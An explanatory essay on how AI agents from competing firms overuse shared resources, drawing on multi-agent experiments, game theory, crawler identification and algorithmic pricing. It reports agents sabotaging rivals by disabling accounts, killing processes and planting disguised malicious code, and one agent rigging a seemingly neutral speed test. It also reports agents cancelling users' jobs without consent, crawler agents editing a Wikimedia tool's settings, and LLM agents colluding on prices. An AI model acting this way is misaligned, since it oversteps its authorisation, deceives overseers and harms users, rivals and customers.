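In one task, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text in which AI companies measure use. The budget was too small for everyone's jobs. In one scenario the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the group had 100 million. Each researcher described the deadlines for their own jobs and the consequences of missing them. The agents could start, shrink or cancel any job, including somebody else's. The score was the value of the completed work, as a share of the best possible result:

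| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can message one another | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

Among the teams that could exchange messages, larger ones scored lower, and the factor most closely associated with their lower scores was using tokens on work that never finished. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted also fell, from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. This kind of restraint is not useful, because the tokens still have to reach the most valuable jobs.

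Other agents interfered too much. The GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. An AI judge decided what counted as consent, and the researchers didn't check its decisions against human ones. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because an agent was at least setting priorities. Colleagues might forgive such interference, but a company would call it sabotage if a competitor's agent cancelled its jobs.

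Some failures had nothing to do with conflicting interests. In another task, agents placed a group food order or made a shared booking, and one user had a special request. The agent completing the order or booking was sent the request in at least 94 per cent of completed runs, but had it in view when it acted in only 47 to 67 per cent. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, and 73 per cent met the request, compared with 46 per cent without the rule. A platform could impose such a rule on rival firms' agents without relying on their generosity.

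Paliskara and colleagues also added a team leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, to the Claude teams that shared the token budget. Teams with a leader beat teams without one at every size, even when the leader could only give advice. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, teams serving 4 or 8 users also beat the single agent. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, where separate agents had to fit in urgent patients and rebook anyone they displaced, better instructions were enough to beat a single agent. Telling the separate agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the work before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent.

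Rival firms couldn't simply copy these fixes. A single agent acting for everyone would have to see each firm's plans, and a leader that ranks jobs by value would need accurate information about them. The researchers wrote the descriptions of users' jobs, whereas competing firms would write their own and might call every job urgent.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

The users who shared a token budget could compromise, but sometimes only one agent can succeed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times with each model, letting it run for four hours each time.

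All the models quickly treated other agents' work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the agents never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a person to decide.

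The newer model was much better at ending the conflict than at avoiding it. In some runs with Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a speed contest between the languages, and the losers gave way. One agent looked for ways to measure speed that would seem neutral but favour its own language. Giving way also meant abandoning the user's instructions, and a delivery company would probably replace an agent that conceded a corridor to a competitor.

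Another of Anthropic's experiments is much more like the crawlers on Wikipedia. The agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that asked for a turn 30 times a second. People competing for the same system might also have asked too often, but not at that rate. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,000 requests per job.

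### Rules that agents write for themselves

Agents that don't hold back individually may still agree to rules that make them do so. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents write laws for GovSim's lake as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the voters what it would do. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs every round. Laws can limit catches, fine agents, move fish between accounts or remove an agent from the group.

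Each of the five agents needs 7 fish a round, or 35 in all, and starves if it has neither caught nor saved enough. A run succeeds if the stock lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, and an agent that the group removes doesn't count as starving. Rehm tested eight models with five runs each, for a total of 40 runs in every setting:

| Fish the lake can supply each round | Success without laws | Success with laws |
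|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain of 22.5 percentage points in the first row could be due to chance. In 12 matched pairs of runs only the group with laws succeeded, and in three only the group without them did. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5 per cent of the time. Correcting for Rehm's six comparisons raises that figure to 21 per cent.

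In the harshest setting, the agents wouldn't vote to remove one of their number, though this might have saved the rest. Removing one early enough could have balanced supply and demand, because the remaining four would have needed exactly the 28 fish that the lake can supply. Across all three settings, laws that would immediately remove a named agent made up 17 per cent of proposals, and only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed. Many were also badly designed, since 91 of the 118 proposed in the harshest setting would have removed two or more agents at once.

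Support for removing an agent depended heavily on how the ballot presented the removal. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and put versions of it to a vote. When the removal was immediate and the ballot named the agent, 8 per cent of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen only in a later round and the ballot showed nobody being removed, 55 per cent were. Two-thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they hadn't simply overlooked it. Oil companies, too, found it easier to agree before drilling showed who had the rich leases.

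A single added sentence had an even larger effect. Without it, agents in the harshest setting voted for their own removal 34 per cent of the time. A reminder of their duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and an appeal to their own interest cut it to 2.5 per cent. A firm that wants to stay in business would presumably choose the appeal to self-interest.

Savings gave the agents a less painful option. When the group started with a treasury of 100 fish, the success rate in the harshest setting rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The treasury could have covered the final shortfall of 7 fish a round for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted. Most groups still failed, partly because the fish stayed in the treasury until the agents passed a law to share them out. Firms that share a resource could build a similar reserve while supplies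 are plentiful.

### Leaders with and without elections

Rehm also let one agent make laws without a vote. Success in the harshest setting was 15 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent under majority rule, but with 40 runs the difference could be chance. This "dictator" approved every law that removed someone, but passed slightly fewer laws overall than the majority did.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested leaders with less power. Before each of six rounds of fishing, four candidates proposed policies and the other agents voted. The winner's policy guided the group, but every agent chose its own catch. The researchers made the candidates range from altruists, who put the group first even when that hurt them, to competitors, who wanted to catch more than the others and leave them with less.

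Across 640 runs with three models, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 per cent more fish and lasted 128.6 per cent longer than groups with no leader. The results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful show how much depended on who led:

| Leader | Total catch | Rounds survived, out of 6 | Groups that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected each round | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
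| Fixed, favouring the group | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

Elections beat the average fixed leader, but that average includes the competitive one. A good permanent leader did better than elections in this test, but voting protects a group that doesn't know in advance which leader is good. Competitive candidates often got no votes. The voters also had an easy choice, because every election included at least one candidate who favoured the group. Leaders also received and reported on a record of everyone's catch, so some of the benefit may have come from better information.

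Competitive agents didn't hold back after losing an election, so a leader who can only advise depends on the others to follow. In groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate took about 11.5 fish a round, while the one who favoured the group took 4.7.

### Whether more capable agents do better

Longer reasoning helped some agents but not others. In the slowest setting of the energy experiment, giving Gemini more time to reason cut the reserve's average shortfall from 46 to 10 per cent, but the same change made no clear difference to GPT or Grok. In the harshest setting, Rehm's groups succeeded 27.5 per cent of the time when they could reason at length, up from 2.5 per cent, and passed almost three times as many laws. All 11 successful groups saved the lake by removing members.

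Rehm notes that this goes against earlier reports that stronger reasoning or greater capability makes models less cooperative. One of those reports, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation. The two findings may be compatible, because better reasoning helps an agent both find a rule that would save the group and see when it would gain by taking more. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't arise naturally from intelligence, or from training each agent to behave well on its own.

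### Copies, colleagues and hidden needs

Most of these groups were copies of one model, which makes them a poor stand-in for a market. Anthropic found that copies tend to make the same choice. When 30 agents began building a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies that could talk to one another settled on the same strategy and then all broke their agreement at once. Agents from different suppliers would probably make different mistakes, which could soften a rush on a resource but could also make it harder for the agents to agree on a rule.

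Few of the agents represented competitors. The researchers who shared a token budget were more like colleagues, and no site in the energy experiment gained when another ran short. By contrast, a delivery company may gain customers when its rival's drones can't fly, which gives its agent a reason to take capacity it hardly needs.

The experiments also left out most of the private information that makes the problem hard. Agents in the energy experiment couldn't see one another's meters, but all four sites had the same needs. Each of Rehm's agents needed 7 fish. An equal split was therefore efficient, or close to it, and the agents didn't have to find out who needed more.

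Groups of agents can fail to use facts that only one member knows, even when they share a goal. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Rival firms' agents would have the same difficulty, and they would also have a reason to hide what they know.

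### An experiment that would settle the question

The best first test is to put one agent in charge of all four sites in the energy experiment. If it also drains the reserve, the problem is poor planning, which a better model or a clearer explanation of regrowth might fix. If it preserves the reserve while four separate agents drain it, the problem is divided control.

The researchers would then turn the sites into competing firms and instruct each agent to maximise its own firm's profit. Each firm's needs would vary between runs, and only its own agent would know them. Some groups would contain four copies of one model and others four different models. For every run, the researchers would calculate the efficient use and the self-interested equilibrium, as in the example with totals of 6 and 8. Groups that stayed near the efficient total without any rules would support the hopeful view, while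 groups that reached or exceeded the equilibrium would show that firms can't rely on their agents' restraint.

After that, the researchers would add messages, self-written rules, contracts with payments, and an auction, one at a time. They would need well over 40 runs for each, since Rehm, with 40, could not rule out chance as the cause of a 22.5 percentage point difference. The firms should also see one another's profits between runs and be free to change their model or instructions, because a group that holds back at first may stop once the others see what its most selfish member earned.

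## Who can observe and punish overuse across company lines?

All four views depend on firms doing what they have agreed or been told to do. An authority has to collect its charges, someone has to uphold a contract, users' rules need monitors, and a protocol helps only if agents follow the plans they send. Some argue that rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can enforce compliance themselves, because a firm that takes too much now will suffer for it later. Others argue that enforcement requires an outsider with power over the firms or the resource.

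### When repeated dealing is enough

In the two-firm example, each firm earns 18 when both take 3 units. If one firm takes 4.5 instead, it earns 20.25 for one round. If its rival responds by never holding back again, both then take 4 units and earn 16 in every later round. This threat is believable because 4 units is each firm's best reply to the other's 4, so neither would gain by cutting back alone.

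Overuse therefore gains a firm 2.25 once and loses it 2 in each round that follows. If the firm values every round at d times the one before, those losses are worth 2d/(1 − d) to it today. Holding back pays when

2d/(1 − d) ≥ 2.25

which means that d must be at least 9/17, or about 0.53. A firm with d at 0.8 weighs a gain of 2.25 against losses worth 8 and holds back. At 0.5 the losses are worth only 2, and the firm overuses.

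Larger groups need more patience, because the one-off gain from overusing becomes larger relative to what the firm then loses in each later round:

| Firms | Each earns if all hold back | One earns by overusing once | Each earns after restraint ends | Lowest d that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 20.25 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 12.96 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 3.27 | 10.71 | 1 | 0.77 |
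| 100 | 0.36 | 9.18 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The value of d depends on both how much a firm discounts later money and the chance that it will still be using the resource. If only delay mattered, software that acts every few minutes would seem to reach even 0.96 easily, since no company values money much less for getting it an hour later. But a crawler operator that discounts the next round to 0.95 and has only an even chance of needing the website again has an effective d of 0.475. Two drone companies that fly over the same suburb every day have a much higher d.

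Slow detection also makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can overuse the resource for ten rounds before its rival notices, the lowest d for two firms rises from 0.53 to 0.94.

### When firms see only the total

All of this requires each firm to see what the other took, which it usually can't do across company lines. Reid and colleagues note that each organisation keeps its own logs and monitoring, which aren't combined by default. A firm may see only that the shared server has slowed down, which could be because of its rival or just a busy hour.

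The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this situation in 1984. In their model, the firms in a cartel try to keep prices up, and each sees the market price but not the others' output. The firms treat a low price as a sign of cheating, whatever its cause, and compete freely for a while before cooperating again.

The same approach works in the two-firm example, but it reduces what both firms earn. Say the server slows down in 10 per cent of rounds when both firms take 3 units and in 50 per cent when one takes 4.5, and that d is 0.95. After each slowdown, both firms go back to taking 4 units for a fixed number of rounds. Five rounds is the shortest punishment that makes taking 4.5 unprofitable. On average, the firms then hold back for ten rounds, punish each other for five and start again. Each earns about 17.3 a round instead of 18, so they lose about a third of the benefit of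 cooperating even though neither ever cheats.

Noise can also make the arrangement fail. If innocent slowdowns happen in 25 per cent of rounds instead of 10, even going back to 4 units permanently won't deter cheating.

Nori Tarui and colleagues studied this problem in shared natural resources in *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* (2008). In their model, users punish more harshly after someone takes too much and then forgive, which sustains cooperation under a wider range of conditions. In the two-firm example, a harsher punishment would be for both firms to take 6 units for a round and earn nothing. Each firm could do better that round by taking less, so it has to expect the punishment to start again if it doesn't take part. With a fish stock, this kind of punishment also causes some of the damage it is meant to prevent.

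### Charging everyone for the total

Kathleen Segerson's remedy, also from 1988, assigns enforcement to an authority that can measure only the total. She was thinking of pollution that a regulator can detect in a river but can't trace to a particular farm. Every firm pays a fixed rate for each unit by which the total exceeds a target, and receives the same rate for each unit by which the total falls short.

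With a target of 6 and a rate of 3, two firms that take 3 units each pay nothing. If one takes 4.5, the total is 7.5 and each firm owes 4.5. The firm that took more earns 15.75, less than the 18 it would have earned by taking 3, and the authority doesn't need to know which firm it was. But the charge also falls on the rival that took only 3, whose earnings drop from 18 to 9.

*A Montero auction mechanism for regulating unobserved use of the commons* objects that such charges are vulnerable to collusion and strategic behaviour, and that they give firms the wrong incentives to enter and leave. In the example, when one firm cuts its use by a unit, both firms' bills fall by 3, so two firms that collude save 6. They would do best by cutting the total to 3 units, half the efficient level, which would earn them 27 from the resource and 18 from the authority, or 45 together instead of 36. A rich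 firm might instead overuse the resource on purpose, to load its rival with charges it can't afford.

Small firms have a different problem, because every firm owes the same amount regardless of size. If outsiders push the total 2 units above the target, a firm that took only a tenth of a unit still owes 6. It may leave even though its own use was worthwhile. If the total is usually below the target, companies have a reason to sign up just to collect the payments.

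The same working paper's alternative is to sell licences in an auction like Montero's and then tax the gap between the licences issued and the total use observed. If two firms hold 3 licences each and total use is 7.5 units, each firm pays tax on the full 1.5 units. The firms' bids set the target, so the authority doesn't have to guess it. A small firm buys few licences and pays no enforcement tax while everyone complies.

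This deals with much of the entry problem, but only among firms that buy licences. A user without a licence widens the gap but pays none of the tax. If the authority rewards use below the licensed total, firms could also collude again by buying licences together and leaving them unused. Both remedies suit a fishery with a fixed list of boats better than a website that anyone can visit.

### The argument that restraint gets copied away

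Reid and colleagues favor an outside enforcer for AI agents. They argue that a company that configures its agents to respect a shared resource is quickly "out-extracted" by companies that don't. In the two-firm example, a firm that limits itself to 3 units while its rival takes 4.5 earns 13.5, while the rival earns 20.25. If companies abandon strategies that earn less, they will all eventually stop restraining their agents.

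Repetition has opposite effects in the two arguments because firms can do different things between rounds. In the repeated game, a firm can see overuse and retaliate, which makes overuse unprofitable and sustains restraint. In Reid and colleagues' account, and in Willis and colleagues' simulation of users who copied the highest earner, firms learn from the winner but cannot single it out for punishment, so repetition destroys restraint.

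Even when an agent responds to a rival's overuse, the response may not deter it. Reid and colleagues cite earlier research on learning agents, by Joel Leibo and others, in which agents that see others taking too much may take more themselves. This looks exactly like the punishment in the repeated game. It deters overuse only if the rival's agent connects the response to its own earlier choice and expects it to stop once it holds back. Otherwise both agents just use the resource faster.

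Reid and colleagues argue that out-extraction happens but don't measure how fast. Restraint should last longer where there are few firms and all of them are visible. A public website has many crawlers, and not all of them are visible.

### Controls and who can operate them

For this failure, Reid and colleagues list no control that a company could usefully apply on its own. They put them all in the shared agreement or in the infrastructure that the agents use:

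| Control | How it works | Who operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the agreement | Each company must cap what its agents have permission to take, or instruct them to protect the resource | Each company, for its own agents |
| Joint testing | The companies run their agents together in a simulation to find collective failures | The companies, in a shared test environment |
| Metered access | Agents can reach the resource only through a system that prices it, sets quotas or rations it | The platform |
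| Automatic slowdowns | As total use passes successive thresholds, agents face rate limits, then throttling, then a pause for everyone | The platform |

A usage limit written into the companies' agreement is the easiest kind to adopt but also the weakest, because a company that sets the cap on its own agents can also raise it. Such a limit works only if the other companies can check that it is being followed, through a meter they trust or a proof of compliance.

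Metered access prevents hidden use because the platform records every unit taken. The platform can then charge or limit each firm without the group punishments or the charges on total use. Metering requires a control point that every unit must pass through. A server has one, and an airspace regulator can create something close to one by refusing to let unregistered drones fly. The open sea has no equivalent, which is one reason the pollock companies needed observers on their boats.

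An automatic slowdown requires data only on total use, but like Green and Porter's price war, it hurts careful and careless firms alike, so it is better suited to preventing a crash than to deciding how much each firm should get. Reid and colleagues add that participants shouldn't know what triggers the slowdown, because their agents would otherwise game it, for example by speeding up just before the limit. However, an honest operator can't plan around a limit it doesn't know.

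When a dispute does go beyond the platform, it moves to negotiation, contract procedures or a court, all of which are far slower than the agents.

### Why robots.txt worked, and why it stopped

Most websites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages each web crawler may fetch and can specify a minimum delay between requests, but enforcement depends on the goodwill of the crawler's operator. If a crawler ignores the file, the server sends it the page anyway. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a system of consent and payment, describes robots.txt as a preference signal that people are trying to use as a licensing system.

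For a long time the request was mostly enough. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, search engines' crawlers identified themselves and slowed down when a server began returning errors. The search engines also sent readers to the sites, so each side had something to lose if the other stopped cooperating, much as in the repeated game.

AI crawlers send back fewer readers, so a site has less to offer them in return for good behaviour. The evidence on how many comply is mixed. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises two studies. One found moderate compliance among AI bots, with some violations by bots that faked their identity, and the other found that the major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, reported that the AI search company Perplexity was using undeclared names and changing networks to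 fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler.

Websites can respond by refusing more crawlers, but this may hurt them too. *terms.txt* reports that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots with mixed uses, so a site that blocks AI training may also disappear from search results. A site's threat to block crawlers is not very believable if blocking them would also lose it readers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5 per cent of the websites it surveyed refused the crawler of Common Crawl, whose public datasets many AI developers use, while 4 per cent refused Google's search crawler.

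### The load on Wikimedia and what blocking does

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation was still citing its 2025 figures for the overall load. Bots' 65 per cent share of the most expensive traffic was nearly double their share of page views, according to IBM. The foundation's enforcement figures date from March 2026, when it was blocking or throttling up to billions of requests a day. It described these as about 25 per cent of automated requests from crawlers that break its rules, which could mean 25 per cent of all automated requests or only of those from rule-breaking crawlers.

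Blocking penalizes crawlers, unlike a line in robots.txt, but crawler operators adapted to it. When websites limited requests from data centres and from individual addresses, operators moved to residential proxies, which mix their requests with those of ordinary households. This leaves a site with little choice but to check whether each visitor is human. The foundation blames these networks for the "verify you're a human" pages now common across the web, so readers have to complete checks meant to catch crawlers.

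### How a crawler can sign its requests

A site can treat a crawler according to its record only if it can recognise the crawler when it returns. The name a crawler gives in its requests is easy to fake, and an internet address may belong to a cloud company that rents it to many customers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a better form of identification. They work for Cloudflare and Google. Their scheme uses a pair of mathematically linked keys, one secret and one public, and works as follows:

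1. The operator publishes its public key at a web address it controls.
2. The crawler signs each request with the secret key and includes that web address and an expiry time, ideally no more than 24 hours ahead.
3. The website fetches the public key from the address, or uses a stored copy, and checks that it matches the signature.
4. The website can then log, limit or block the address as it would any other name.

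A valid signature shows that someone who holds the operator's secret key signed the message. Meunier and Major note that it doesn't show who runs the crawler or whether the crawler is harmless. The scheme also doesn't give one website a way to warn another. If a signature covers only the website's name, anyone who observes the request can copy the signature and use it on the same site until it expires. Operators can prevent much of this reuse by also signing the page address and the type of request.

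Companies already use the scheme, although it was still a working-group draft at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, in September 2026. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reports that OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, that Amazon's agent platform signs by default, and that Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures for the sites they serve. The directory still calls signing "niche on the open web". According to TechWyse, Google signs only some of its agents' requests and advises sites to keep checking addresses and names as well.

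### Paying for each page

A site that can recognise a crawler can also charge it. Crawlbase (2026), a company that sells scraping tools, reports that on 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default, accepted signatures as proof of identity and opened a trial of "pay per crawl". The website sets a price per request. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay gets a refusal that states the price, and it can then repeat the request and accept that price. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the website.

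This resembles the Pigouvian tax, with two differences. The site sets the price and may aim to earn money from its content, so the price could be well above the cost of the load. Also, only crawlers that Cloudflare can detect receive the price. It isn't clear how many have paid.

Wikimedia's content is free, so it charges companies for service. Since 2021, its Enterprise product has sold high-volume access with guaranteed uptime and a support team. Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* notes that several technology companies, but not OpenAI, have partnerships with the foundation. Paying customers put less strain on the public servers, but crawlers that don't pay can use any capacity this frees up.

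### A name that lasts and a firm that pays

Punishing only the offender requires identifying it, which isn't necessary when punishing a whole group. Reid and colleagues point out that a record of past conduct is useless if an agent can return under a new identity. Meunier and Major's scheme, designed for honest operators that want websites to recognise them, allows this because an operator can abandon one web address and set up another.

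A website can still give crawler operators a reason to keep an established name. Suppose a crawler with a good record gets a higher limit worth $10 a day to its operator, and a new name needs 30 days to earn it. An operator that has to start again loses about $300, so it won't cheat to gain less than that if it expects the site to catch it. The Wikimedia Foundation's rule that stronger identification brings higher limits creates a similar incentive. The rule doesn't deter an operator that prefers to stay anonymous and use a million household connections.

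The firm named as an agent's owner must also be able to pay fines, because the agent itself has no money to lose and, as Reid and colleagues note, faces no real consequences for breaking a rule. If a firm gains 2.25 each time it overuses the resource and gets caught one time in ten, a fine has to exceed 22.5 to deter it. A fine of that size wouldn't deter a subsidiary with only 10 in the bank, unless its parent company is liable or it has put down a deposit. A firm probably also has to be liable for overuse it didn't order, or it would have a reason not to look closely at what its agents were doing.

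Wikimedia's experience with OpenAI shows how much of this is missing. The foundation had to investigate on its own to link the agents to OpenAI, and it complained about how much difficulty and effort this involved. Besides heavy traffic, it found edits to a citation tool's settings, which the agents had apparently made so that the tool would fetch data from other websites. If that had worked, those websites would have received requests from Wikimedia's servers, and their operators might have blamed Wikimedia.

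OpenAI is about as lasting and solvent a firm as an enforcer could hope for. In a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), the company said it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity. The foundation's main sanction so far has been publicity, which may matter to a well-known company but won't trouble an unknown operator.

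### A test of peer enforcement

A large website could test whether crawler operators can restrain one another, using crawlers that sign their requests. In some weeks, chosen at random, it would publish each operator's hourly use and lift its own limits on them, keeping only an emergency pause to prevent a crash. In other weeks it would enforce its limits as usual. If total use stayed about the same, even when traffic was heavy and after new operators had joined, that would show the operators can restrain one another. A third set of weeks, in which the site published only total use, would show how much that restraint depends on knowing how much each operator used.

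The site would also have to watch its anonymous traffic. If requests from signed crawlers fell and requests from household connections rose by the same amount, the operators would have hidden their overuse instead of reducing it.

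## When does protecting a resource become collusion?

When rival crawler operators agree to limit how much each takes from a website, they may keep the site running. But if taking less also means selling less, the agreement may let them charge their customers more. Coordination among competitors is collusion when it benefits them at the expense of customers or excluded rivals.

The two-firm example can describe either resource protection or collusion. Until now, each unit was worth 12 − X because the firms were wearing out a shared resource. If the firms instead share only their customers, 12 − X can be the price those customers pay. The firms still earn 32 together when they choose separately and 36 when each holds back to 3 units. But holding back now raises the price from 4 to 6, so customers lose 14 while the firms gain 4.

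An agent's offer to take 3 units if its rival does the same would read the same whether the agents were protecting a resource or colluding. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agents whose only goal was profit used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices. One of them proposed, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". A similar message that proposed a catch size instead of a price could be an attempt to conserve fish.

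### A cut that lowers the price and one that raises it

A fishery can have both effects at once. Take the earlier fish stock, which can reach 100 and grows fastest at 50, and measure it in thousands of tons. Each boat costs $1 million a year and catches 0.5 per cent of the stock. The price per kilogram is $16.40 minus $1 for every thousand tons landed. Once the stock has settled, the results are:

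| Boats | Stock (thousand tons) | Yearly catch (thousand tons) | Price per kg | Firms' profit | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20 | 6.4 | $10.00 | $0 | $20m | $20m |
| 40 | 50 | 10.0 | $6.40 | $24m | $50m | $74m |
| 29 | 64 | 9.2 | $7.20 | $37m | $43m | $80m |
| 16 | 80 | 6.4 | $10.00 | $48m | $20m | $68m |

The buyers' gain is the difference between what the fish are worth to them and what they pay. Under open access, boats keep joining until there is no profit left, at 64 boats. If the firms cut the fleet to 40, the first year's catch falls to 4,000 tons and the price jumps to $12.40. But the stock then recovers, and buyers end up with more fish at a lower price than before the cut.

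Cutting the number of boats to 29 costs buyers a little and saves the firms more, so their combined benefit is highest there. Any further cut benefits only the firms. Going from 29 boats to 16 gains the firms $11 million and costs buyers $22 million.

The catch and the price are the same with 16 boats as with 64, so you can't use those figures to tell a cartel from a badly overfished sea. The size of the stock can also be misleading, because the firms with 16 boats could truthfully report that they had quadrupled it.

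Protection is easier to distinguish from collusion when the resource, such as a server or an air corridor, has no stock to rebuild. If a corridor can safely hold 40 drones and the operators agree to fly only 30, the lower limit makes nobody safer and may raise delivery fees. This risk remains even if Montero is right that his auction stays efficient when bidders collude, because the auction accounts for what licences are worth to the firms but not what their customers pay.

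### Oil quotas in Oklahoma and Texas

American states limited oil output for decades and defended the limits as conservation. The physical case for the limits was strong. In the 1920s the Federal Oil Conservation Board estimated that firms racing one another to pump recovered only 20 to 25 per cent of a field's oil, while controlled pumping could recover 85 to 90 per cent.

*Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) examines quotas on five large oil fields between 1926 and 1935. Agreement came fastest on fields with few firms. At the Yates field in Texas, six firms agreed on limits within two months of the field's discovery. Although their contract was working, they later asked the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil, to enforce it because they feared antitrust prosecution.

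Large firms generally supported the limits, since they bore more of the damage from hasty pumping. Small firms relied more on oil that drained from their neighbours' land, and many fought the quotas or broke them. More than 50 firms in the East Texas field challenged the quotas in court or appeared on lists of violators, and only one of these was among the 24 largest.

Regulators tried to win over the small firms by setting quotas per well instead of per acre, so a firm could raise its share by drilling more wells. By February 1933, small firms in East Texas had a well for every 9 acres, compared with every 14 for the large ones. The large firms got their limit on output and the small firms got a larger share of it, but a congressional committee later reported that the rules had contributed to 23,000 unnecessary wells in East Texas. At $26,000 each, those wells cost nearly $600 million.

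Libecap and Wiggins took the price of oil as given, so their evidence shows who gained from slower pumping but not who gained from higher prices. People at the time were certainly concerned about the price, which oil from East Texas had helped push from about a dollar a barrel to as little as 10 cents in 1931. In 1932 Texas allowed its commission to treat output beyond "market demand" as waste, and until 1972 the commission used demand forecasts to help set monthly limits. In the early 1960s many Texas wells were allowed to run for only about eight days a month. Falling demand doesn't make a reservoir lose pressure faster, so conservation alone can't explain a limit that followed demand.

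The quotas probably also saved oil. Libecap and Wiggins cite a comparison of 20 fields after 15 years of production. Fields discovered before regulation were producing 8.6 per cent of their peak output, compared with 73.9 per cent for those discovered afterwards. Part of that difference arises because limiting early output lowers the peak. Estimates of the quotas' effect on costs conflict. The economist Morris Adelman calculated that they raised production costs by $4 billion a year, while industry sources credited them with avoiding $10 billion a year of needless drilling in four states.

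### Pricing software that nobody told to collude

The oil companies had to meet, vote and lobby. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that software can reach high prices without any of this. The programs it studied used Q-learning, a way of learning by trial and error which choices pay best. In a simulated market, they consistently learned to charge above competitive prices without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones. Firms can use the same strategy to sustain restraint over a shared resource.

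The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in things such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Because adopters might have differed from other stations anyway, the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt.

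Clark and Ershov (2023) report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. In places with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where all had adopted than where none had. Margins didn't rise where only some had adopted, or at stations without local competitors. An earlier version of the study put the rise at 28 per cent for pairs of stations that both adopted, so the size of the increase is less certain than the overall pattern.

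In markets where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices. This would discourage anyone from cutting first, but it doesn't prove an agreement, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by the brands or software firms. Rival stations may also have used the same software, since Harrington (2024) writes that one supplier's product was widely adopted in Germany.

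LLM agents can skip the long training that Q-learning needs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, and they could see each other's past prices but couldn't talk to each other. They quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. The researchers report the same result with the newer GPT-5.2.

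Small differences in the wording of the instructions mattered. One version added a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Another repeated the importance of profit, and agents given that version earned close to what a monopolist would. They also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such writing affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then raised its price by about 5 per cent of the monopolist's markup.

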